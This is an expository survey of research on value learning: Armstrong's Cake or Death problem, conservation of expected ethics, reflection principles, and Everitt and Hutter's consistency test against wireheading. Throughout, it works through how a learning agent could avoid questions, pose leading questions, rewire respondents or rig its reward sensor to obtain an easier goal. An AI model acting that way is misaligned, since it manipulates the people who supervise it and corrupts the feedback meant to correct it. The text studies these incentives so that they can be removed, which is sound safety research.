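# Learning a utility function without influencing it: designs, consistency conditions and trade-offs

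## Why an agent that learns its goal may try to influence what it learns

In value learning, an artificial agent infers its goal from evidence, such as people's answers, instructions or behaviour, instead of starting with a complete statement of it. The approach appeals to researchers because writing human values directly into a machine is very hard and mistakes could do serious harm. If a machine learns values, somewhat as a child does, its programmers have room to correct it.

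An agent that is still learning its goal is usually acting as well, and its actions can change the evidence it learns from. It can choose whether to ask a question, decide who answers it, and word it to favour one reply. If some goals are easier to satisfy than others, an agent that tries to score as high as possible may have a reason to steer its learning towards an easy one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called this behaviour motivated value selection. The literature on it is mostly theoretical. Researchers define an agent, work out what it would do in a small invented case, and look for a condition that removes the incentive.

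### Utility, belief and policy

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities given the action. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth 3, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial from numerical scores, the counterpart is the reward function, which scores a history of actions and observations.

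Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about what its programmer wants and hears a remark that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The odds become two to one, and the probability of the favoured hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history. "Ask first, then do whatever the programmer recommends" is a policy, and so is "never ask".

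In value learning, the agent is unsure about its utility function, so it gives each of several candidates a probability. Armstrong writes C(u) for the statement that the utility function u is the correct one, and P(C(u)) for its probability. Together these probabilities make up the agent's value estimate. A utility function is correct here if the agent's learning procedure counts it as correct, and Armstrong takes no stand on whether moral truths exist. Whoever designs the procedure decides what evidence changes P(C(u)), and by how much.

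### Learning a fact and learning a goal

An agent has little reason to avoid evidence about ordinary facts. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. This is because the agent can always ignore the evidence and choose as it would have without it, and it gains whenever the evidence points to a better choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. Besides being free, the evidence must concern states whose probabilities do not change with the agent's acts, and the agent's prior probabilities must meet some technical requirements. The theorem also assumes that the agent's values are settled.

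A value learner's values are by definition not settled, and its actions may well change the probability that a given utility function is correct. So Good's guarantee does not apply to value learners without further argument.

Armstrong attributes the difference to the agent already having values while it learns new ones. Designers cannot avoid this by starting the agent without values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. Most values give an agent a reason to keep them, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it. The problem is worse when the agent learns while it acts, because its current values guide its actions and those actions produce the evidence it learns from.

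Armstrong suggests that an agent that learns by asking questions could influence the answers by questioning people when they are tired, exploiting ambiguous words, or asking leading questions. An agent that generalises from examples could also choose which ones to present. People tend to judge pulling a lever to divert a train, so that it kills one person, differently from pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally much alike. The agent could present whichever case gets the judgement it prefers. It could also use more extreme methods, such as bribing or threatening a respondent, or taking over the communication channel and writing the answers itself.

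Armstrong's forum post *Learning values versus learning knowledge* (2016) gives a more everyday example. An AI that only needs to understand people gains from knowing exactly what they mean by "chocolate bar". If the AI is then told to make chocolate bars and left to fill in the definition itself, a loose definition makes the task easier, and one that covers any collection of more than one atom makes it trivial. The AI might well keep the accurate concept under another name, because it still has to understand people.

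Readers of the post objected that the example was rigged. They said that humans manage with incomplete definitions of nearly everything without exploiting every gap, and that only a peculiar design would separate the terms of the goal from the rest of the system's knowledge. A defender answered that connecting the two is not enough, because something must still make the labels in the goal converge on their intended meaning. The sceptics are still right that intelligence alone does not force a system to distort its definitions. The incentive to do so comes from particular ways of combining learning with maximising, so the argument has to be based on the formulas.

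### Dewey's value learner and Armstrong's formula

*Value learning*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, traces the proposal to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that reinforcement learners pursue high expected reward, which differs from human goals, so very capable ones would often act against those goals. His alternative, the value learner, can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

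Dewey's agent looks ahead over complete interaction histories, meaning sequences of everything it might do and observe up to some final time. In simplified notation, with e for the evidence so far, it gives an action a the score

sum over h of P(h|e,a) × (sum over u of u(h) × P(u|h))

and takes the action with the highest score. The bracket values each history h by the utility functions that the agent would think likely at the end of h.

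*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, uses an example to show why the agent should use its future weights rather than its current ones. A drone has to bring someone a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. It starts with equal weight on "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the workplace", and it can find out where the customer is at a small loss of value. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1. By the drone's current weights, either destination is worth 0.5 and would still be worth 0.5 after it found out, so it has no reason to find out. By the weights it will have once it knows, the delivery is worth 1, so the drone will find out only if it uses those later weights.

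Armstrong's formula of 2015 has the same shape, with worlds w in place of histories:

sum over w of P(w|e,a) × (sum over u of u(w) × P(C(u)|w))

To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent first scores each possible world. It multiplies the utility that each candidate function assigns to the world by the probability that the function is correct in that world, then adds up the results. It then weights each world's score by the probability of that world, given the evidence and the action, and sums over all worlds. Two worlds can differ in ways the agent never observes, whereas a history contains only what the agent did and saw. In a footnote, Armstrong faults Dewey for failing to separate worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

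The agent's learning is all in the term P(C(u)|w). Armstrong had presented the formula by 2012 in a forum post, *Cake, or death!*. In one of the post's examples of this term, the probability that "murder is bad" is the correct morality is 99% in a world where every programmer the agent asks says so. This is harmless in itself, but less so if the agent caused the programmers to say it.

In both formulas, once the designers have fixed the learning rule, the bracket is a number attached to each world or history. The agent is therefore an ordinary maximiser of one complicated utility function, as *Value learners & wireheading* observes of Dewey's version. Such an agent gives the learning process no special protection. A world in which the evidence favours an easy goal and the agent meets that goal gets a high number, however the evidence came about. The post proposes testing such designs by imagining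 a button that rewrites human brains and checking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent.

### Cake or Death: judging later acts by present values

In Armstrong's worked example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One assigns 1 for every cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other assigns 1 for every person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which utility function is right without losing any utility, and the answer will make it certain.

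The example is deliberately absurd. The numbers one and three matter because they make death the easier goal to score on. Three worlds are possible.

| World | What happens | Value by the cake function | Value by the death function |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | The agent asks, hears "cake" and bakes one cake | 1 | 0 |
| w2 | The agent asks, hears "death" and kills three people | 0 | 3 |
| w3 | The agent does not ask, and kills three people | 0 | 3 |

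In w3 the agent is still evenly divided, so it values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, and it kills.

Armstrong begins with a common variant of the formula, which replaces P(C(u)|w) with P(C(u)|e,a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action. The change looks minor. But the agent does not know what the programmer will say, so this probability is 0.5 for both functions, whether it asks or not, and it stays at 0.5 in every world. The scores are:

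- Asking: the cake baked in w1 counts for only half its value, 0.5, and the three deaths in w2 likewise count for 1.5. Both worlds are equally likely, so the score is the average of the two, which is 1.
- Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The agent does not ask, and three people die. In w1, the later agent would be sure that cake is right and value its cake at 1, but the present agent values that cake at only 0.5. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. The agent uses its present values to judge what its future self will do with different values.

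Under this rule, the agent never expects to gain by asking a question about values, however important the answer. Without asking, it can already take the act that ranks highest under its current mixture of values. An answer can only leave that choice unchanged or lead the agent to an act that ranks no higher under the same mixture. For the same reason, the agent will tend to resist any change to its values.

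Armstrong's own formula removes the fault. With P(C(u)|w), the cake function has probability 1 in w1, the death function has probability 1 in w2, and each stays at 0.5 in w3. Asking now scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, as in *Cake, or death!*, while not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent asks.

### When the agent foresees the answer

The problem returns if the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer, if asked, will say "cake". World w2 is then impossible, so asking is certain to lead to w1 and scores 1 × 1 = 1. Not asking still leads to w3 and still scores 1.5, so the agent again doesn't ask and kills three people.

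This time the agent does judge its future acts by its future values. The defect is in how its value estimate responds to evidence. Hearing the programmer say "cake" would move the estimate to 1, but knowing that she would say it does not move the estimate at all. Armstrong compares the agent's preference for ignorance to plausible deniability. He calls this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, and it arises whenever an agent can predict which way its own action will shift its values.

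The agent may avoid asking even if it is not certain that the answer will be "cake". If it gives that answer probability q, asking scores q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3, or 3 − 2q, while not asking still scores 1.5. The agent therefore stops asking once q passes 0.75, a threshold that Armstrong does not compute but that follows from his set-up.

Avoiding the question is only one possible result. If the numbers are reversed, so that the agent can bake three cakes or cause one death, and the foreseen answer is still "cake", asking now scores 3 and not asking scores 1.5. The agent would therefore give up almost 1.5 units of utility to be told what it already expects to hear. With the original numbers, the agent could also have an option that Armstrong leaves out of the calculation, a leading question certain to draw the answer "death". If the learning rule takes that answer at face value, the leading question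 scores 3, against 1.5 for silence and 1 for an honest question, so the highest-scoring action is to manipulate the programmer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found this family of faults in agents that learn a reward function while they optimise for it. Such agents may push the learning in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" what they already know, and they may take decisions that are worse according to every reward function in question.

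London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for values, showing that under broad conditions an agent gains in expectation by pausing to refine its values before it acts. One of their conditions is that the agent's present valuation of an act equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. The agent in the sophisticated problem badly violates the analogous condition, because it now values baking at 0.5 and killing at 1.5 but knows that after asking it would value them at 1 and 0. Armstrong's remedy is a similar condition, which he calls conservation of expected ethics and which requires that no action change the expected future value of P(C(u)). He does not know how to build an agent that meets this condition in general, so he also designs one that is indifferent to changes in its goal.

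A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suspected that the problem comes from what Armstrong means by a "world". In w3 the programmer never speaks, so nothing in w3 tells the agent which function is correct. One can instead define a world to include what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. An agent that foresees "cake" then knows it is in a world where the programmer would say "cake" if asked, which remains true even if the agent doesn't ask. If P(C(u)|w) is set accordingly, the agent gains nothing by not asking, and the commenter concluded that the problem seems to go away.

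*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) presents a model with much the same effect. The model treats the correct utility function as a fact about the environment that the agent cannot see directly and that determines what the programmer will say. The agent's objective stays fixed while its beliefs about it change. With even odds at the start, baking at once scores 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. The model also works when the agent can foresee the answer. In this model, an agent that gives probability q to hearing "cake" must give the same probability to cake being right, so killing at once scores 3 − 3q and baking at once scores q. Asking scores 3 − 2q as before, and no value of q between 0 and 1 makes either alternative better. As Abel and colleagues put it, the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding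 information.

This works because the programmer's answer is evidence about something that was already true. If a leading question would get the answer "death" whatever the truth, the agent would learn nothing from the answer and gain nothing by asking. But in other designs, people's answers determine which goal is correct, as when a designer tells the agent to adopt whatever goal its programmer states. A leading question then sets the agent's goal. The model of Abel and colleagues doesn't solve the problem for these designs.

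### Three ways an estimate can depend on an action

A rule that an agent's action must not affect its value estimate has to specify which kind of dependence it forbids. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a work on rational choice, gives examples that distinguish three kinds.

Something **depends evidentially** on an action if learning that the agent takes the action changes the probability of that thing. For example, if a lesion made people love smoking and also gave them lung cancer, while smoking itself did no harm, seeing someone light a cigarette would still raise the probability that she will get lung cancer.

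Something **depends causally** on an action if intervening to change the action would change that thing. For example, if a scribe copies whatever number a calculator displays, changing the display would change what the scribe writes.

Something **depends subjunctively** on a decision if it would have been different had the decision procedure given a different output, whether or not the decision causes it. For example, two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum because they carry out the same calculation, although neither affects the other.

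## Requiring that no action change the expected estimate

Armstrong states conservation of expected ethics as an equation. For every candidate utility function u and every action a open to the agent, he requires that

E(P(C(u)|a)) = P(C(u)).

The left side is the agent's expected probability for u after it takes action a and observes the result. The right side is its current probability for u. The estimate can still change a lot. For example, an agent that assigns probability 0.5 each to the cake and death utility functions can ask a question that will move the probability of the cake function to 0 or 1, provided it considers the two answers equally likely, because 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", the left side for the cake function is 1, so the right side must also be 1.

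Armstrong writes the condition with conditional probabilities, so read literally, it forbids evidential dependence. In a footnote, he declines to define what it means for something to happen if the agent "would" choose an action, so a causal reading is also possible.

### What the condition adds to Bayes' rule

The condition copies a fact about ordinary Bayesian belief. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, and h is some hypothesis. Its later probability for h will be P(h|o) in one case and P(h|not-o) in the other. Weighting each by the chance of that observation gives

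P(h|o) × P(o) + P(h|not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h).

This is called conservation of expected evidence. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an infection cannot expect a test to raise that estimate on average. If a positive result has a 25% chance and would raise the estimate to 60%, a negative result must lower it to about 7%.

The identity holds for each action separately. An agent that is going to ask expects its later estimate to average P(C(u)|ask), and one that is going to stay silent expects an average of P(C(u)|don't ask). Bayes' rule does not require these two numbers to be equal. In the version of Cake or Death where the agent foresees the answer "cake", they are 1 and 0.5, which violates no rule of probability. Armstrong's condition adds the requirement that the correctness of a utility function be independent of the agent's actions.

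In a 2014 LessWrong post, Armstrong preferred to compare actions with each other, requiring the expected estimate to be the same after any action a as after any action b. He argued that comparing each action with the present estimate gives too much weight to doing nothing, which is also an action.

Designers have to build this requirement in, because some learning rules do not conserve expected evidence by themselves. Some readers of the post thought the requirement redundant, since a Bayesian agent conserves expected evidence anyway. A reply in the comments gives the example of a child who knows his mother will say it is wrong to take a cookie if he asks her. By the child's rules, taking the cookie becomes wrong only when she says so, so he takes it without asking.

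### Reflection principles

Armstrong compares his condition with the reflection principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, people who know what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) writes that your credence in a claim, supposing your later credence will be r, should be r. Your present credence then equals the later credence you expect on average.

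*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) extends the idea to desires. Its principle of Desire Reflection requires the present desirability of anything to equal its expected later desirability. You violate the principle if you would pay 10 cents today to change your drink for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant can then collect 20 cents for leaving your order as it was. The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. According to a footnote, you may know you will like oranges better tomorrow, as long as you don't now prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning you will prefer an orange.

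Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which requires that updating on evidence not by itself produce violations of Desire Reflection. In his example, a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you learns something, and is allowed to advise you but not to tell you what they learned. You should take the friend's advice, and your better-informed later self is in the same position as the friend.

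Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, argued that his own condition was too weak, and Ryan Carey commented there that the condition is roughly Weak Desire Reflection. The two are similar, but the argument from the friend covers only part of what a value learner needs, because it assumes that the later self has the same utilities and more information. If an agent uses a leading question to get someone to answer "death", its later self may have a different goal and no new information.

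The reflection principle for beliefs has the same weakness. In one of the counterexamples that Briggs collects, a drug makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it should not believe now that she can fly. In another, a magician is so persuasive that you know he will convince you of something you now doubt. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement. Briggs concludes that the principle applies only to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence.

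A value learner therefore cannot meet Armstrong's condition through foresight alone. Suppose an honest question is certain to bring the answer "cake" and a leading question is certain to bring "death", and the learning rule accepts both answers. The condition would then require the present probability of the cake function to be both 1 and 0. Because this is impossible, the designers must change the rule so that at least one answer loses its effect. The condition does not determine which one, so an agent could satisfy it by trusting the leading question and ignoring the honest one.

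The version for desires can fail even when an agent's goal stays the same. This matters because Armstrong also describes the sophisticated Cake or Death problem as a gap between an action's present value and its expected later value. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines Mary, who can buy a lottery ticket for $1 with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Through an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She sensibly decides to buy. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. Either way, she will then hope that she didn't buy, since that would have saved her a dollar. If she is now confident that she will buy, she expects her later valuation of not buying to be around $500, although she currently values it at close to nothing. Mary makes no mistake and her goal never changes, so a gap between present and expected later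 valuations does not prove that an agent's goal is drifting. A condition on P(C(u)) is therefore a better test than one on the value of actions.

### Statements that mix facts and values

Armstrong's paper shows that the condition does not remove the incentive when a statement combines a value with a fact. The agent is again evenly split between cake and death, but it doesn't know which is easier to make. It can make three of the easier one or one of the harder one, and someone will tell it which is easier before it chooses. Left alone, it will make three of the easier one and count them at half value, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

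Now suppose a reliable source is going to tell the agent that the moral option is the hard one. Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will know that option is the moral one and will make one of it at full value. The score falls to 1, so the agent has a reason to avoid the source. If it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, it would score 3 and have a strong reason to ask.

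Conservation of expected ethics holds throughout. The sentence is symmetric between cake and death, so each function has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent hears it. But it changes how the values are connected to the facts. Given that cake is easy, hearing that the moral option is hard lowers the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0. The 2014 post makes the same point with different numbers. The agent gets one attempt, the hard task succeeds 10% of the time, and the sentence lowers the agent's score from 0.275 to at most 0.1.

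Several readers of that post could not see why the prospect of bad news should give an agent a reason to avoid hearing it. They reasoned that if an act turns out to be worth 0.1 when it might have been worth 1, a sensible agent is disappointed but gains nothing from not knowing. Good's theorem supports them for an agent with a settled goal. Armstrong's agent, however, also uses its value estimate to score the outcome, so ignorance can raise its score. If nobody tells it which option is moral, three units of the wrong thing still earn 1.5.

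### Rewiring the people who answer

The 2016 post gives a shorter and more alarming set of counterexamples. The agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions and learns from people's answers. It can keep quiet, ask casually or ask emphatically. It can also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. Armstrong points out that all five acts conserve expected ethics.

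Random rewiring produces each answer half the time, so the expected probability of either function stays at 0.5. Reversing the answers also keeps it at 0.5, but only because people were equally likely to give either answer. If the robot gave cake a probability of 0.7, reversing the answers would lower the expected probability to 0.3 and violate the condition. Random rewiring would still satisfy the condition if the robot made the answer "cake" 70% of the time.

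Armstrong does not ask whether an agent would want to do this, but the answer follows from his formula. Suppose the agent can produce either one cake or three deaths. If it rewires the population, it produces one cake half the time and three deaths the other half, for a score of 2. Asking an honest question also scores 2, and not asking scores 1.5. The agent is therefore indifferent between consulting people and overwriting them. If honest answers took slightly longer to arrive and the delay reduced its utility at all, it would choose to overwrite. If no honest answer were available, it would give up as much as 0.5 units of utility to have its goal settled by what amounts to a coin toss.

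A third kind of robot combines this with the mixed statements. If the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is easy, it could build a robot that finds out and then rewires people to say that option is the moral one. Cake and death are equally likely to be easy, so the expected probability of each function is still 0.5, and the agent scores 3. The condition therefore lets the agent manipulate people in favour of the easier goal, as long as the agent can't tell beforehand which goal that will be.

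### The stronger version

Armstrong had already strengthened the condition in the 2015 paper. For every fact h, as well as for every u and a, the agent must satisfy

E(P(C(u)|h,a)) = P(C(u)|h).

This condition requires that no action change the expected estimate, even supposing that some fact h is true. The original condition is the special case in which h is a tautology and so carries no information.

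In the mixed case, let h be "death is easy". If the agent asks and hears that the moral option is the hard one, the probability of the death function given h is 0. The stronger condition requires this probability to be 0 even if the agent does not ask, and the same reasoning applies to cake. An agent that can foresee the answer will therefore make the hard option whether or not it asks. Asking and not asking both score 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the source.

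The robots also violate the stronger condition, although the 2016 post does not discuss this. Let h be "people would answer 'cake' if left alone". Given h, the probability of the cake function is 1 after an honest question, 0.5 after random rewiring and 0 after a reversal. No single value of P(C(u)|h) can equal all three, so a learning rule that takes rewired answers at face value violates the condition. For the robot that makes people name the easy option, let h be "cake is easy" instead. Given this h, the robot's action gives the cake function probability 1, while an honest question leaves it at 0.5.

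### An innocent learner who fails the test

Taken literally, "every fact h" covers too much. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that it may be necessary to restrict the facts considered, but gives no example. To construct one, suppose a learner with no wish to manipulate anyone gives even odds to cake and death, and can ask either her mother, who is right 90% of the time, or her father, who is right 60% of the time.

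Her learning conserves expected ethics in the original sense. If she asks her mother, her probability that cake is right is equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.1, and if she asks her father, 0.6 or 0.4. The average is 0.5 either way. But let h be "she is told 'cake'". Given h, the probability that cake is right is 0.9 if she asked her mother and 0.6 if she asked her father. P(C(u)|h) cannot equal both, so her learning violates the stronger condition just because one parent is better informed than the other.

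She also has a good reason to care whom she asks. If she can bake one cake or kill three people, not asking scores 1.5. Asking her father also scores 1.5, because she kills whatever he says. Even if he says "cake", killing is worth 1.2 (three deaths at a probability of 0.4) and baking is worth only 0.6 (one cake at 0.6). Her mother's answer can change the decision. If she says "cake", baking is worth 0.9 and killing 0.3, and if she says "death", killing is worth 2.7. Asking her scores the average of 0.9 and 2.7, which is 1.8. A condition that ruled out this difference in scores would rule out ordinary learning from better sources.

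The problem comes from conditioning on an event that the learner's own action helped to produce. The meaning of "she is told 'cake'" depends on whether her mother or her father is speaking. The 2014 LessWrong post had a narrower condition, limited to events that are independent of the actions being compared. Armstrong felt that this was sufficient, but he did not trust his intuition because he had felt the same about the original condition.

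Whether h is excluded depends on what "independent" means. She has a 50% chance of hearing "cake" from either parent, so learning which one she asks does not change the probability of h. If independence is only probabilistic, h is still a permitted fact when she compares the two questions, and she still fails. Causal independence excludes h, because her choice of parent changes what she hears whenever the parents disagree.

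In this example, she cannot control facts such as "cake is hard" or "her mother would say 'cake' if asked", and an honest Bayesian learner passes the test on them. Given that her mother would say "cake", the probability that cake is right is 0.9 whichever parent she questions, because her father's possible answers average out. The restriction requires designers to decide which facts the agent cannot affect, and a later proposal bases the whole learning process on that decision.

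### Wanting to learn, and building the agent

An agent that meets the stronger condition and judges its future acts by its future values has no reason to avoid free information about values, facts or mixtures of the two. It also does not seek such information for its own sake. Armstrong notes that the agent will investigate its values only to make better decisions, and that it would be indifferent to changes in its values if it could not affect the world.

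Designers might want more than this, especially early on, when an agent should be finding out what people want. Armstrong warns that adding an incentive to learn inevitably creates situations in which the agent has an incentive to avoid learning something. His example is an agent that expects someone to contradict its previous teachers and so make it "unlearn" part of its values.

The size of the effect depends on the bonus, as the example of the same learner shows. Her mother has said "cake", so she is 90% sure, and baking one cake is worth 0.9. She can now consult a second adviser, who is as reliable as her mother and makes errors independently. The adviser will agree with probability 0.82, in which case she is almost 99% sure and still bakes. If the adviser disagrees, she is back to even odds and chooses three deaths, worth 1.5. Consulting the adviser is therefore worth 0.81 + 0.27 = 1.08,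 which is 0.18 more than baking straight away.

Suppose her designers also give her a bonus for ending at least 90% sure of one goal. She would already qualify for it, and hearing the second opinion would give her an 18% chance of losing it. If the bonus is greater than 1, she will refuse to hear the opinion.

Armstrong defends such additions by arguing that designers who start from the two conditions can calculate effects like this one and set the bonus accordingly. In other designs, he argues, these effects would be hidden in the agent's ordinary motives. A forum post from the previous year, *Proper value learning through indifference*, likewise recommends making the agent indifferent to changes in its values and putting any desire to improve them in a separate, adjustable module.

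All this assumes an agent that meets the stronger condition, but the 2015 paper does not construct one. Armstrong's only suggestion is to start with initial probabilities for the utility functions and the facts, then normalise them by adjusting the numbers until the required equalities hold. He doesn't know whether this can work in general or whether outliers and extreme values would distort the result.

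A crude version shows why outliers are a concern. Suppose the designers set the probability of the cake function to the plain average of the probabilities the agent would assign it after each available action. An honest question leads to 1, silence to 0.5 and a leading question to 0, so the average is 0.5. If the agent discovers three more ways to force the answer "death", the average drops to 0.25. The agent's estimate would depend on how many ways it had to corrupt the answer, even if it never used any of them.

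## Allowing only actions that keep reward predictions consistent

Armstrong's condition leaves designers to find a learning rule that satisfies it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps a simple Bayesian rule and restricts the agent's actions instead. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it would then expect to see match the rewards implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. This restriction is meant to prevent wireheading, in which a reinforcement learner seizes control of its own reward signal.

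### Wireheading

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments reported in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, who placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats became addicted to pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep. A reinforcement learner could do something similar if it can reach the sensor or program that produces its reward. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent tries to win, but a more capable one realises that it can alter its sensors to always report 1, and the game then no longer matters to it.

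Reward hacking means getting reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The agent exploited a badly chosen score but did not interfere with the scoring system. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for interfering with how reward is measured, which makes it one kind of reward hacking.

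Learning agents wirehead in small simulated worlds when they can. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment on DoorKey, a task in which an agent must use a key to get through a door. The agents' reward depended on keeping an internal need satisfied. They solved the task on 71 of 80 random seeds when they had no tampering action, but on only 2 of the same 80 when they had one.

An agent that maximises a utility function over states of the world, such as positions on the chessboard, gains nothing from a false reading. But someone has to write that function by hand, and in terms of the agent's internal description of the world, which its designers may be unable to interpret. Everitt and Hutter propose an alternative called value reinforcement learning, in which people still control the agent by giving rewards, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about a utility function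 it does not know.

### Two predictions of the same reward

The agent takes one action a, which produces a state s. A principal, the person or program whose goal the agent should learn, observes the state and issues an **inner reward** ř = u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent sees the **observed reward** r = d_s(ř) instead of ř. Here d_s is the **delusion function**, which describes how the agent's sensor changes the signal in state s. An accurate sensor leaves ř unchanged, while a sensor fixed at 1 turns every inner reward into 1.

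The agent has two sets of beliefs, B about what it will experience and C about its goal. B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function, which Armstrong writes as P(C(u)). C also implies a reward prediction, C(r|s), which is the total probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r.

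After observing r in state s, the agent rules out every function that gives s a different value and rescales the rest:

C(u|s,r) = C(u) / C(r|s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.

This formula treats the reading r as though it were always the inner reward. Everitt and Hutter assume that B(r|s) and C(r|s) agree in every state where the sensor reports the inner reward accurately. If the sensor is fixed at 1, B(1|s) is 1, but C(1|s) is lower unless every candidate function gives the state the value 1.

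### Why learning from reward is not enough

An agent that may take any action scores each one by

V(a) = sum over s and r of B(s|a) × B(r|s) × (sum over u of C(u|s,r) × u(s)).

As in Armstrong's formula, the agent uses the beliefs it will have after the evidence arrives. But the only functions left after it observes r are those that give s the value r. The state is therefore worth r under all of them, and the bracket equals r. What remains is the sum of B(s|a) × B(r|s) × r, which is the expected observed reward. The unconstrained value learner therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser. (The formula needs at least one candidate function that fits the reading, since otherwise C(r|s) is zero.)

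Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess game that can end in a neutral position or a loss for the agent. The neutral position is worth 0 under both utility functions, u1 and u2. The loss is worth −1 under u1, the true function, and 1 under u2. The agent correctly considers u1 more likely, with C(u1) = 2/3 and C(u2) = 1/3.

If the agent loses and leaves its sensor working normally, it expects a reading of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so losing is worth −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0. But if the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, the reading is certain to be 1, which fits only u2. The agent would become sure that losing is good, so it values this action at 1 and chooses it. The rigged sensor has the same effect as the leading question in Cake or Death.

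### The consistency test

An action is **consistency-preserving** if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r|s) = C(r|s).

The constrained agent chooses the action with the highest V(a) among those that pass. Applying the definition to the chess example gives these results:

| Result and sensor | Probability of readings −1, 0 and 1 under B | The same under C | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
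| Neutral, honest | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Loss, honest | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, fixed at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Loss, fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Loss, sign reversed | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |

The agent now compares 0 for the neutral position with −1/3 for an honest loss and chooses the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter state that the sensor fixed at 0 and the sign-reversing sensor are both consistency-preserving. By their definition, this is true in the neutral position, where the reading is 0 in any case, but not after a loss. The sign-reversing sensor would meet the definition after a loss only if u1 and u2 were equally likely. This error does not change the agent's choice in the example.

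The proof that the constraint removes the incentive to wirehead has two steps. The first is a lemma that if an action passes the test, the expected posterior probability of every utility function equals its prior. That expected posterior is the sum over r of B(r|s) × C(u|s,r). B(r|s) equals C(r|s) when the action passes, so it cancels the C(r|s) in the denominator of the posterior. This leaves C(u) multiplied by the number of rewards r for which u(s) = r. A utility function gives each state one value, so that number is 1 and the sum is C(u). The result is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics that holds in each state separately.

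The second step puts the lemma into the value formula. For every permitted action,

V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s|a) × C(u) × u(s).

An action's score no longer depends on the observed reward, so the agent cannot raise the score by changing what its sensor will report. It can only seek states that are better according to its current beliefs about the goal.

The constraint still lets the agent learn from particular readings. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not tell you whether there is any milk, but seeing some should. A forbidden action is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

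Over several steps, an agent that maximised the reduced formula directly would learn nothing if C(u) stayed fixed, and would resist learning, as in the naive Cake or Death problem, if C(u) changed after each reward. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by having the agent judge actions by its later beliefs and allowing only actions that keep its reward predictions consistent.

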